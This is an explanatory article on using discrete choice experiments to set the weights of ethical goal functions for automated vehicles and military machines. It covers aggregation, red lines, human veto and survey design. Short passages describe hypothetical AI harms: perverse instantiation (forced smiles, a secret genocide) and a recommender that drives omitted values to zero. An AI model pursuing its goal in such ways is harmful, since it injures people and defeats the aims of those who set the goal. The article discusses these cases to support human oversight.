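# Choice model experiments for eliciting and validating ethical goal functions for intelligent systems

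## What a goal function is and how choices can reveal one

A goal function, also called a utility function, is a formula that assigns a number to every possible outcome of a machine's actions. The machine is designed to make that number as high as possible. An ethical goal function states the moral and legal values that a society wants a machine to respect. A mission goal function covers one task or operation and must comply with the ethical one. Choice model experiments, which economists call discrete choice experiments, are one way to find out what such a formula should contain. People choose between described options in a survey, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of the options influenced their choices.

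Researchers turned to goal functions partly because of the limits of rules. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argued that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and surprise an autonomous machine may meet, because there are too many combinations of situations and actions. They wanted people to give the machine objectives instead, in a form that specifies the utility of every possible outcome. In 2019, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO added that rules can also conflict, and that somebody then has to weigh one against the other without any help from the rules themselves. With a goal function, people do this weighing in advance.

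### A vehicle that weighs four things

Elands and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vehicle that has to take a passenger from A to B. The passenger cares about comfort and arrival time, society cares about safety and the environment, and the vehicle's goal function combines all four. Suppose the vehicle can take a fast main road or a quiet back road, and each road has a score from 0 to 10 on every goal, with 10 the best. (The numbers are invented.)

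| | Main road | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 7 | 6 |
| Safety | 5 | 9 |
| Environment | 3 | 7 |

The simplest goal function multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 0.4 on travel time and 0.2 on each of the other three, the main road gets 6.6 and the back road 6.0, so the vehicle takes the main road. Swapping the weights of time and safety lowers the main road's total to 5.8 and raises the back road's to 7.0, so the vehicle takes the back road, although neither road has changed. A smaller shift in weight from time to safety is enough to change the choice, because the two totals are equal when the safety weight reaches about 0.27.

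The same weights can also produce different behaviour on different days, which is why the approach appeals to its designers. If a traffic jam cuts the main road's time score from 9 to 7, its total under the original weights falls to 5.8, and the back road wins. The vehicle estimates the current state of the world, predicts what each available action would change, scores the results and takes the action with the best score. Since predictions are uncertain, someone must also decide, separately from the weights, whether the machine should maximise the average score over the possible results or guard against the worst one.

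An ethical goal function usually needs to include more than outcomes. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) draw on moral psychology to argue that people consider together who acted, what they did and who suffered from it. A function that scores only outcomes would miss much of what people object to. The experiments therefore include features such as whether the vehicle broke the law or whether the injured person had caused the danger.

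### Why the weights are the hard part

Most people would count both safety and travel time as goals, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. An engineer can measure travel time with a clock and roughly estimate risk from accident records, but no instrument measures how many minutes a given reduction in risk is worth.

Elands and colleagues observe that in conventional systems, the manufacturer and its programmers often settle ethical trade-offs implicitly in the code. They propose instead that the legislator set the ethical weights, that the commander set the weights for a particular mission, and that the ethical function be published so that outsiders can inspect it. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a similar reason for making utilities explicit: people can then argue about whether they are appropriate and vary them to see when the decision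 changes. (The figure of 0.27 above came from a small exercise in varying utilities.) The textbook also notes that people do not have a common utility function. Aliman and Kester accept this, and in their scheme a society has to agree on which features may count, how to combine individual views and how to measure success, while each person keeps his or her own weights.

That still leaves the job of finding out what each person's weights are.

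### What a choice gives away

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) used choices to do this for automated vehicles. In one question, respondents chose between two possible actions of a vehicle, or picked neither. Under the first, a person who has already lived a full life and is a victim of outside circumstances suffers a minor injury and a little distress, and the vehicle commits a minor traffic infraction and does a lot of environmental harm. Under the second, the injury and distress are the same, but the person has lived only part of a life and bears no responsibility for the situation, and the vehicle breaks the law severely and does minimal environmental harm.

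A question like this is called a choice task. The options differ in features called attributes, such as legality, and the values an attribute can take, such as "minor infraction" or "severe violation", are called its levels. The weight of an attribute or level is its effect on an option's score.

A single pick reveals rather little. Someone who takes the first option may want to avoid the severe violation, or may prefer that the injury fall on the older person. But it does rule something out, and the two roads show how. A respondent who picks the back road from the table must have weights for which its total is higher. Subtracting one column from the other gives

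$$4w_{safety} + 4w_{environment} > 5w_{time} + w_{comfort}$$

Next, make the back road slower, so that its time score falls from 4 to 2, and ask again. If the respondent now switches to the main road, the inequality turns round, with a 7 where the 5 was:

$$4w_{safety} + 4w_{environment} < 7w_{time} + w_{comfort}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that comfort and environment each have a weight of 0.2 and that all four weights add up to 1. Two answers are then enough to place the weight of travel time between 0.27 and 0.33. More tasks, with other combinations of levels, would narrow this range and make it possible to estimate the weights of comfort and environment instead of assuming them.

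Real answers are messier. People contradict themselves, they differ from one another, and the inequalities from a few hundred picks will generally have no common solution. So researchers use a model that leaves room for chance, in which a better score makes an option more likely to win without guaranteeing it. Gros and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Choose the model: the attributes, their levels and the formula that turns them into a score.
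2. Gather choices, with enough tasks to estimate the weights but not so many that respondents tire.
3. Fit the model. A computer searches for the weights under which the recorded picks would have been most probable.

The most common model for the last step is the logit model, in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores.

### Why not simply ask?

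Asking people to rate the importance of each attribute would be much easier than running a choice experiment, but a rating doesn't make them give anything up. They can call everything very important, and many do, especially where a low rating would look bad.

Most of the direct comparisons come from medicine, where choice experiments are common. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, asked 198 physicians to rate seven attributes of a prescription and also to choose between hypothetical prescriptions. In the ratings, each attribute received between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total importance, close to the 14.3% that an even split would give. In the choices, safety for the fetus accounted for 71% of the total, and the physician's own experience with the medicine accounted for 1%, compared with 14% in the ratings.

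Part of that gap comes from how the researchers calculated the shares, so it is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks. They computed an attribute's share in the choices from the distance between its best and worst levels, and the worst level for fetal safety was a significant effect on the fetus. A milder worst level would probably have produced a smaller share. The ratings weren't tied to any particular range. Yao and colleagues warn against interpreting the difference as a subconscious preference revealed by the choices.

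A fairer comparison of choices and ratings uses the same range for each attribute in both. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports on 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium who completed both a choice exercise and a rating exercise. In the rating exercise, they scored the improvement from the worst to the best level of each attribute. Five-year survival ranked first and extreme tiredness second by both methods, but survival had 59–63% of the weight in the choices and 31–33% in the ratings. For the Italian patients, raising the chance of survival from 10% to 40% counted about four times as much as cutting the risk of extreme tiredness from 60% to 10% under the choice weights, but less than twice as much under the rating weights. A machine would therefore accept some trade-offs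 under one set of weights that it would reject under the other.

The reason the ratings come out flatter is uncertain. In a small follow-up, the researchers gave 14 of the Italian patients 100 points each to divide among the attributes, so giving more to one left fewer for the others. The resulting weights were closer to those from the choices. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the idea that having to give something up makes the difference. Sometimes even the top-ranked attribute changes. In *Using a discrete choice experiment to inform the design of programs*, a study of colon cancer screening in North Carolina, the attribute that participants named as most important matched the one derived from their choices for only 66 of 148 people.

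The weights estimated from choices may still not be the true ones. Gros and colleagues point out that people may take shortcuts when a task is complicated. A patient who looks only at survival and ignores the other four rows will produce a very large weight for survival, and it is hard to tell from the model whether that weight reflects a shortcut or a conviction. The more modest case for choice tasks is that they require people to make trade-offs, which is what a goal function is for.

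### Where the method comes from

These experiments are based on random utility theory. The Nobel Prize committee's account of Daniel McFadden's work, for which he shared the 2000 economics prize, starts with the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), who treated choice as probabilistic. In 1974, McFadden connected their mathematics to economic theory by assuming that each person picks the option with the highest utility, where the random part of utility represents what the analyst does not know about people and options. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* cites both McFadden's theory and the economist Lancaster's theory of value as the basis of the method, which assumes that every attribute has its own utility.

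Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, McFadden's team surveyed travellers and used his models to forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. A model can forecast a total accurately even if its weights are wrong. McFadden later admitted in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

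Analysts can infer preferences from actual behaviour, such as the trips people make (revealed preferences), or from answers to hypothetical choice tasks (stated preferences). Revealed preferences avoid the concern that people say one thing and do another, but they may reflect circumstances the researcher never sees, and they cannot cover options that do not exist yet. McFadden came to think that well-structured hypothetical choices help a good deal in forecasting demand for new products. For an ethical goal function, there is hardly any alternative to stated preferences. A driver in a crash has no time to compare the victims' ages with the legality of a swerve, so records of real behaviour contain few considered choices of this kind. Researchers therefore use stated preferences, despite the weakness that nobody gets hurt if a respondent makes the wrong choice.

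### The 2019 research agenda

Elands and colleagues proposed using the method for machines' goals in the 2019 TNO article, published in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*. They wanted to use goal functions to keep military systems under meaningful human control, and they said that the advantages they claimed for this still needed scientific testing. The first item on their research agenda was the "conception, verification, and validation of ethical and mission goal functions", and they announced that choice model experiments would begin within the coming year. They cited two earlier choice studies as models, one about people's aversion to taboo trade-offs and one about changing German attitudes to sheltering refugees. The agenda also covered how the systems behave, including systems that learn, and how to build and test the systems.

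Conception means deciding which attributes the goal function contains, what form it takes and what its weights are. Choice experiments contribute most directly to setting the weights.

Verification means checking that the goal function was estimated correctly and that the machine acts on it. If respondents' answers imply a weight of 0.4 for safety, verification should catch an analysis error that changes it to 0.04. It should also detect when a route planner has the correct weights but picks the road with the lower score.

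Validation means checking that the goal function is the right one, so that people accept the behaviour it produces. A vehicle can pass every verification test and still fail validation. The back road may run past a school when nobody included noise among the attributes, or people may be appalled to see on the street the trade-offs they accepted on a screen. Specialists in choice experiments use "validity" more narrowly, to mean that the estimated trade-offs match respondents' real preferences. A goal function needs this too, but it is not enough, because the people who must live with the machine may not be the people who answered the survey.

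Aliman and Kester suggest validating a goal function both before and after deployment. Before deployment, people would experience simulated events as films, audio stories or virtual reality while researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant the experience feels from moment to moment. After deployment, researchers would track a measure such as society's satisfaction with the system over time. People would have to agree on that measure before anyone combines their preferences into a function. Because moral views change, they would also have society evaluate and update the function at regular intervals, much as a democracy holds elections.

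## Ethical and mission goal functions and who sets them

Elands and colleagues proposed choice experiments as part of a larger scheme for keeping military machines under human control. They saw several problems with how armed forces make decisions now. Soldiers often have to interpret ethical and legal guidelines themselves, sometimes in a hurry. Commanders rarely quantify how an action serves a mission's goal, so they tend to measure effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, instead of effects. It is also hard to tell who is responsible for the result of a decision, because so many people and automated steps contribute to it.

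Under their scheme, a machine should make the decision that qualified people would make in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information.

### From the legislature to the courts

Suppose an army wants an unmanned vehicle to bring medical supplies to a field hospital. (The example is invented, but the steps are those of Elands and colleagues.)

1. The legislature sets the ethical goal function. It covers the values of society and the laws of war, and preferably applies to any type of operation.
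2. The government and the military authorities set the strategic goals of this mission and its rules of engagement, which limit when and how forces may act.
3. The commander writes the mission goal function, with weights for things like speed of delivery and risk to the vehicle. It must comply with the ethical goal function and the rules of engagement.
4. The machine predicts and scores the results of the available courses of action and proposes the best one, with an explanation.
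5. The commander approves or vetoes the proposal, and can still abort the mission later if the machine performs badly or departs from its goal function.
6. If something unlawful happens, the courts decide who is to blame, using evidence from the commander, the manufacturer and the machine.

Before deployment, the manufacturer has to test the machine against the ethical goal function and various mission goal functions. The machine may never change its own goal function. If the legislature has not supplied an ethical goal function in time, the commander may write the ethical part, and the legislature can evaluate those choices.

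A commander who vetoes a plan that follows from the goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify the decision in court. That is reasonable if the plan was good, but it also gives a commander a reason to let a plan go ahead despite having doubts about it.

Elands and colleagues do not define mathematically what it means for a mission goal function to comply with the ethical one, and the definition can change which course of action the machine chooses. Suppose course A scores 8 on the ethical function and 4 on the mission function, while course B scores 3 and 9. If the machine adds the two scores, the courses tie at 12. A commander who doubles the weight of the mission gets 16 for A and 21 for B, and a large enough weight could outweigh almost any ethical objection. If the ethical function instead sets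 a minimum score, for example 5, then B is ruled out whatever the mission's weight. To keep its authority over the commander, the legislature would have to set such a minimum or fix the relative weights itself.

### Who decides for civilian vehicles

An ordinary car has no commander, and its manufacturer and owner both have an interest in the weights. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that neither should set them. If manufacturers did, cars of different brands might behave differently in the same dangerous situation. The developers Reed and colleagues talked to also wanted clear guidance instead of having to decide for themselves.

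In 2017, Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger choose whether a self-driving car protects others, protects everyone equally or protects the people inside. Reed and colleagues oppose it because a passenger's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Manufacturers would still decide what the car does under each setting.

Under one proposal, elected legislators would set the ethical goal function after public consultation. An international body would create a common framework, each country would fill in its own values, and a car crossing a border would switch to the local function. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier or more comfortable than another within the limits of the ethical goal function, much as a commander can pursue different missions within them.

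When Reed and colleagues wrote this, no legislator had supplied such a function. In *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) has since used choice experiments to build one, but survey respondents have no authority to bind anyone else. In the procedure Gros (2024) proposed, members of the public help choose the attributes, and regulators then check them against existing law. A legislature can use a choice experiment to learn what people prefer, but it must still decide how to act on those preferences.

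### The average result or the worst one

A complete set of weights does not determine what the machine will do when the results are uncertain. Suppose the supply vehicle can cross a bridge or go through a valley, with a 10% chance of trouble on either route. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| | No trouble (90%) | Trouble (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90 | 10 | 82 | 10 |
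| Valley | 70 | 60 | 69 | 60 |

The average here is the expected utility, the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. With the same goal function, a machine that maximises expected utility takes the bridge, while one that makes the worst result as good as possible takes the valley.

Both methods have drawbacks. With averages, a likely gain can outweigh a rare disaster, so the machine chooses the bridge until the chance of trouble reaches about 29%. Worst-case scoring ignores probability, so the machine would choose the valley even if the chance of trouble were one in a million. It is also sensitive to which results are listed. If the list included a one-in-a-million rockslide in the valley with a score of 0, the machine would choose the bridge again. Worst-case scoring therefore needs a rule about which results are too unlikely to count, and that rule has to take probability into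 account.

Designers of automated vehicles have combined ethical and mission goals. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) accounts for the overall risk to road users, the differences in risk between them, and the greatest possible harm. The differences matter because the path with the lowest overall risk may put one person in exceptional danger. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three factors and gives each its own weight.

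In the supply example, if the machine scores each route by a mixture of its average and its worst result, it chooses the valley once the worst result has more than about 21% of the weight. Setting that percentage is an ethical judgement. Elands and colleagues mention both methods but do not say who should choose between them. If nobody else does, the programmers will, and they will again be making ethical trade-offs in the code. Choice experiments do not automatically help either. The injuries in the vehicle question described earlier were certain, so the answers do not show how people feel about a small chance of a terrible injury.

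### Red lines

Elands and colleagues also suggest combining the goal function with a few fixed rules, such as the rules of engagement. The machine discards every course of action that breaks a rule and then picks the best-scoring one from the rest. A very large weight would not have the same effect, because a big enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any finite weight. If a rule forbids using the bridge, the vehicle takes the valley even if the bridge scores 99. Elands and colleagues accept that the machine will sometimes choose a lower-scoring action as a result, but they expect people to trust it more and understand its behaviour more quickly.

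Rules cause problems when people want exceptions. Reed and colleagues discuss cars that might exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement because obeying the rule would be more dangerous. They want the car to compare the risks of complying and not complying, which a hard-coded ban would prevent.

Uncertainty also makes red lines harder to draw. Nearly every drive carries a tiny chance of killing someone, so a machine that took "never kill a civilian" literally could not drive. Somebody has to decide how large a chance is too large, which still means trading safety against other goals. Red lines are easier to apply to things the machine does, such as firing a weapon without permission, than to results that it can only make more or less likely.

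### Scoring the whole event

Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for people's happiness. A machine built on this idea would use a function $U(s')$, where $s'$ is the state of the world after the action. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, think this is dangerous because it can lead to perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In one of their examples, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles.

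A better description of the goal would help with that case. Psychologists' measures of well-being include relationships and meaning, which a frozen smile does not provide. But Aliman and Kester argue that a good description of the goal is not enough. A machine told to make all people flourish might carry out a secret genocide that left only a few people, who flourished without knowing about it. The final state would be what the designers asked for, but the way the machine reached it would be horrific.

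Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores the whole transition:

$$U(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the resulting state. This function can give different scores to two cars that arrive at the same time with nobody hurt if one ran a red light. The starting state can matter as much as the action. Most people would prefer a future with ten billion very happy people to one with a thousand times as many whose lives are barely worth living. But if the larger population already exists, reaching the smaller one may involve mass death, and people might well reject the change.

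Mathematically, the result can include the past, so that "everyone flourishes after a genocide" is a different state from "everyone flourishes". The longer form is therefore not strictly necessary. It isn't new either, since Aliman and Kester point out that engineers who train machines by reward already use functions of both kinds. Its advantage is practical, because a designer who has to fill in all three parts is less likely to forget the action and the starting point.

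Aliman and Kester also add a subscript for the person making the judgement, so the full expression is $U_x(s, a, s')$. They think moral judgements depend on a person's body, experiences and surroundings, and change over time, so they do not offer augmented utilitarianism as a theory of right and wrong. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) describe it as a blank scaffold that people fill in with whatever they care about.

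This keeps engineers from imposing their own moral philosophy on everyone else, but it also leaves the scaffold with no reason to reject a prejudice that most people share. That reason would have to come from the law or from an agreement about which attributes may count. In *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, Aliman, Kester and colleagues say that goal functions should ideally encode "what humans should want". A choice experiment finds out what people do want, which is only part of that job.

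### Adding people together

Ideally, each person would watch a film of every possible transition and rate it. Aliman and Kester accept that this would never work on a large scale, and they propose an approximation for each domain, such as driving. With slightly simplified notation, it is

$$U_{all}(s, a, s') = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ w_{n1} f_{n1}(C_1) + w_{n2} f_{n2}(C_2) + \dots + w_{nj} f_{nj}(C_j) \right]$$

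There are $N$ people and $j$ clusters of related attributes. One cluster, $C_1$, might hold all the attributes related to physical harm. For each cluster, person $n$ chooses a preference function $f$, which turns the levels of the cluster's attributes into a value, and a weight $w$. Each person's weights add up to 1. The formula calculates a weighted total for each person, as for the two roads, and then adds these totals together.

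The preference functions are easy to overlook, but they can decide the result. Imagine a car that can either brake in its lane or mount the pavement to avoid a collision, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Safety | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Anna gives safety a weight of 0.8 and lawfulness 0.2, while Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If both take the scores as they are, braking gets 0.49 from Anna and 0.74 from Ben, a total of 1.23. Mounting the pavement gets 0.70 from Anna and 0.47 from Ben, a total of 1.17, so the car brakes.

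Suppose that Ben cares most about avoiding the worst violations and less about the difference between a small offence and none. One way to express this is with a square root, which turns his 0.25 for lawfulness into 0.5. Mounting the pavement then gets 0.62 from him and 1.32 in total, so the car mounts the pavement. Ben still prefers braking, but less strongly than before. An experiment that estimated everyone's weights correctly but assumed straight lines would have got this decision wrong.

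Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting, because each person has one vote to distribute over the clusters. But people have equal influence only if their preference functions cover the same range. If Ben's values ran from 0 to 10 and Anna's from 0 to 1, Ben would nearly always get his way. Adding up scores is only one way to combine views, and a society could use a voting rule instead. Aliman and Kester also allow for a shortcut in which representative experts, for example from the legislature, write a function that imitates the total.

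### How many attributes are enough?

Aliman and Kester draw on cybernetics, the study of control systems, to argue that an ethical goal function should include many moral attributes. Under Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system can cope with varied problems only if its responses are varied enough. They apply the law to ethics by imagining an attacker who knows what people find right and wrong and searches for cases that the goal function gets badly wrong.

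A goal function might include injury and legality but not who caused the danger. An attacker can expose this omission with only two cases, identical except that the injured person caused the danger in one and was an innocent bystander in the other. The function scores both the same, though many people would not. Since the function cannot change what people care about, the designers have to add the missing attribute.

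No choice of weights can make up for an attribute missing from an ethical goal function, but not everything that affects people's judgements belongs in the function. Aliman and Kester cite research in which people judged a crash more severe when it involved a self-driving car than when a human was driving, whatever the cause. The language in which people read about a case can also affect their verdict. A perfect model of human judgement would include these quirks, but it is doubtful that anyone wants a car to act on them.

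Extra attributes also require researchers to collect more answers, since there are more weights to estimate. By 2022, Aliman and Kester were looking for the smallest set of elements that could accommodate the main ethical theories, and they arrived at four: the agent, the action, the person affected and the person judging.

### Separating the aim from the method

The division of powers depends on engineers being able to separate a machine's goals from how it pursues them. Aliman and colleagues treat problem-solving ability and ethical values as independent axes. A route planner coded always to choose motorways mixes the two, because that rule contains a judgement about time, noise and safety that may never have been stated.

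If the goal function is a separate part, the legislature can raise the weight of safety without anyone rewriting the planner, and engineers can improve the planner without changing the values. The separation also makes it easier to assign blame after an accident. If the weights led the machine to accept too much risk, the people who set them are responsible, but if the weights were fine and the machine predicted the results badly, the manufacturer is responsible. Gros proposes a similar split for cars, with developers concentrating on technical performance and regulators on ethical compliance.

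Aliman and Kester's assumption is weaker than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that agents can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. The assumption requires only one workable design in which people can choose the goal freely, because builders can then use that design.

It is less clear which designs qualify. Aliman and Kester include deep-learning systems, which learn from large numbers of examples. Gros is more sceptical about cars that learn to drive directly from camera images. Without an explicit ethical goal function, such a car might put efficiency ahead of safety without anyone realising. Gros prefers a hybrid, in which a learned network recognises objects and a layer of explicit reasoning applies the goal function. The separation is still incomplete, because the goal function depends on the network's output. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian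 as a shadow, the weight on pedestrian safety has no effect.

### When the function is wrong

A machine that follows its goal function faithfully will also follow any mistakes in it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a simplified model in which the machine's function includes only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. They proved that if the machine keeps raising its score until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine can trade whatever is left of it for more of the attributes the function includes. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the harm to people has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

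They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. If none of the four can be negative, the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the site starts there with a goal function that includes only revenue and engagement, the machine will push these two up to about 7.1 each and the other two down to zero. Its score on that goal function rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

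A car choosing between two roads can do much less damage than a machine in this model, which can keep changing the world indefinitely, so the theorems are more worrying for machines with many options and a lot of time. But adding attributes won't solve the problem, because the result holds if even one is missing. Aliman and Kester concede that an ethical goal function can only be an approximation, since nobody can ask people about every possible future.

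The scheme of Elands and colleagues has three safeguards against a bad goal function, the most obvious being the veto. It works if the commander has time to think and can see what is wrong. The machine's explanation may not help much, because an explanation in terms of the goal function will omit whatever the function omits. Time is also a problem, since fast decisions are one of the main reasons for using such machines. *Moral programming* recalls an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. An automated bottle factory fills up with unsaleable bottles before its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and he goes bankrupt as a result.

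Red lines do not depend on anyone reacting in time. A rule against killing would stop the secret genocide even if the survivors flourished. But people can only draw red lines around harms they have thought of, and someone who forgot an attribute in the goal function probably did not write a rule about it either.

Regularly updating the goal function has the best theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up better off, even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine's behaviour, if they keep changing its function as the state of the world changes. The website's designers, for example, would notice that diversity was falling and add it to the function. Aliman and Kester build such updates into their scheme, and Reed and colleagues expect legislators to adjust the function, or even take the cars off the road, if accidents show that it is unacceptable.

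For this to work, people have to notice the loss while they can still reverse it. They also have to update the function before the machine can do serious damage, which would be hard for a legislature.

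## Designing the experiment: attributes, options and choice tasks

Researchers settle much of a goal function before anyone answers a choice task, when they decide which attributes can receive a weight, which trade-offs people will face and what counts as an answer. Better statistical analysis can rarely correct a bad design decision afterwards.

### Choosing the attributes

Most teams start with a long list of attributes and cut it down. In *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021) describe doing this for an experiment on apps that help people stop smoking. They identified 14 factors through a literature review and interviews, then kept five, partly because people seemed to care about them and partly because they were easy to measure and present. For an ethical goal function, the second criterion is a problem because it may exclude harms such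 as an insult to someone's dignity, which is harder to measure and present than a broken leg.

Experiments typically use five to seven attributes, because people struggle to compare more. Gros and colleagues began with ten candidates from biomedical ethics and moral psychology. They kept the five that participants in earlier experiments had consistently rated most relevant, and added environmental harm because participants had suggested it. Ratings are a reasonable filter, but they favour attributes that most people find fairly relevant over those that a minority cares about intensely.

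A pilot then shows whether people understand the questions. Gros and colleagues tested their questions on ten people, some of whom found it incoherent that a death could cause little psychological harm to anyone, so the researchers removed such combinations. In *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, pilot participants had to explain the key concepts in their own words. Some misunderstood the rates of true positives and true negatives, so the researchers added a short training and a quiz. Without them, the weight on accuracy would have measured people's reaction to something other than accuracy.

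A moral factor that the researchers leave out gets no weight, but it can still affect the other weights. Suppose a choice task gives the age of an injured pedestrian but not whether the pedestrian was looking at a phone. Respondents who think of young people as careless may assume that a young pedestrian was, and show less concern for the young. The weight on age then partly reflects their views about blame. A car using that weight would protect a careful teenager less than it should, even if its cameras detected no phone.

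### Levels, and how quickly they multiply

The levels of an attribute have to be far enough apart for people to care about the difference. Szinay and colleagues give the example of an app's star rating. Hardly anyone minds whether it is 4.7 or 4.8, but people do mind if it is 4.0. An experiment that used only 4.7 and 4.8 would make ratings look unimportant. Attributes with more levels also tend to come out as more important. Giving every attribute the same number of levels, as Gros and colleagues did, avoids this.

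Levels can also be too far apart. Gros and colleagues expected that respondents choosing between a death and a scratch would avoid the death and ignore everything else, so they never mixed severe and mild physical harm in the same task. This made the other attributes easier to study, but the answers don't show how much lawbreaking or pollution people would accept to turn a death into a minor injury. For these comparisons, the researchers used a fixed rule that the option with the milder harm is always better.

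A profile is one complete combination of levels. With $A$ attributes of $L$ levels each, there are $L^A$ profiles, so four two-level attributes give $2^4 = 16$ and six four-level attributes give $4^6 = 4{,}096$. The number of possible questions grows even faster. The 16 profiles form 120 pairs, and the 4,096 profiles form 8,386,560 pairs, which would take one person more than two and a half years to answer at ten seconds each without a break.

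### Which questions to ask

A full factorial design uses every profile. It lets researchers estimate the effect of each attribute and the interactions between attributes, where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. It is far too big for most experiments, so researchers select a fraction of the profiles.

The traditional selection is an orthogonal design, in which the attributes vary independently of one another and each level appears equally often. It works well if there are no interactions. Suppose there are three attributes with two levels each, and the researchers use four of the eight profiles. (The scores are invented and show how respondents really feel.)

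| Injury | Law | Victim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Kept | Young | 0 |
| Severe | Kept | Old | −2 |
| Minor | Broken | Old | −1 |
| Severe | Broken | Young | −5 |

These respondents take off 2 points for a severe injury, 1 for breaking the law, and another 2 if the car does both. They do not care about age. But profiles with young victims average −2.5 and those with old victims −1.5, so an analyst who assumes that the attributes' effects add up will conclude that respondents take off an extra point for harming a young person. The same calculation gives −3 for a severe injury and −2 for breaking the law. Together with a constant of 1, these weights reproduce all four scores exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from these scores. A car that used these weights would favour the young, although no respondent wanted it to.

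Moral judgements may well contain interactions like this. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that one feature's moral weight can depend on which other features are present. To estimate a particular interaction, researchers have to anticipate it when they design the experiment and include enough profiles.

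D-efficient designs are now more common than orthogonal ones. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of choice experiments on medical AI, 13 of 25 used a D-efficient or closely related design and seven an orthogonal or similar one. The aim is to estimate the weights as precisely as possible from a limited number of answers. Each weight has a margin of error, and the errors in different weights can be linked. A table called the covariance matrix, written $\Omega$, contains both kinds of information. A D-efficient design minimises

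$$\text{D-error} = \det(\Omega)^{1/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of weights. The determinant, $\det(\Omega)$, reflects the size of the region in which the true weights probably lie. A computer tries out many sets of questions and keeps the one with the lowest D-error it can find, even if the attributes in it are somewhat correlated.

A predictable answer reveals very little about the weights. In a logit model with two options, the information from an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, if the differences in attribute levels stay the same. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 for a split of 95 to 5, about a fifth as much. Calculating $p$ requires the weights, which the experiment is supposed to find, so the computer needs rough guesses about them, known as priors, to choose the tasks.

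Researchers take their priors from earlier studies or a pilot. If they have none, they can set all the weights to zero, which assumes every option is equally likely to be chosen. They can also give each weight a range of plausible values, which makes the design Bayesian. *Preferences of healthcare providers for capitation payment in Kenya* used a Bayesian design partly because it is less sensitive to wrong priors. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* had no reliable priors and used an orthogonal design. Bad priors usually make the estimated weights less precise without biasing them, so they are less dangerous than a missing attribute.

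Even an efficient set of questions may be too long for one person to answer. Szinay and colleagues reduced 432 possible profiles to 96, paired them into 48 tasks, and gave each participant one of four blocks of 12.

### When people want neither option

Many experiments include an opt-out, which makes the choice more realistic where people can decline every option, as they can with an app. But someone who opts out reveals nothing about how they would trade one attribute against another. One solution is to ask in two stages. In *Treatment preferences of patients with relapsed or refractory multiple myeloma*, patients first had to pick one of two treatments and could then say they would have taken neither. Szinay and colleagues describe the reverse order, in which only people who opt out get a forced choice.

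A car that stays on course in an emergency might kill someone in one case and hurt nobody in another. Gros and colleagues defined their third option as the vehicle taking no action, but their model gives this option the same score in every situation. A status quo option is more useful if respondents can see what it involves. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) compared health policies with the current situation, so respondents could tell when a policy would save money but lead to more deaths.

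People may also be unable to decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of 20 interviews in which people discussed three choices between kidney patients. They note that participants in the kidney experiments of *Indecision Modeling* (2020) often chose an indecision option when they had one.

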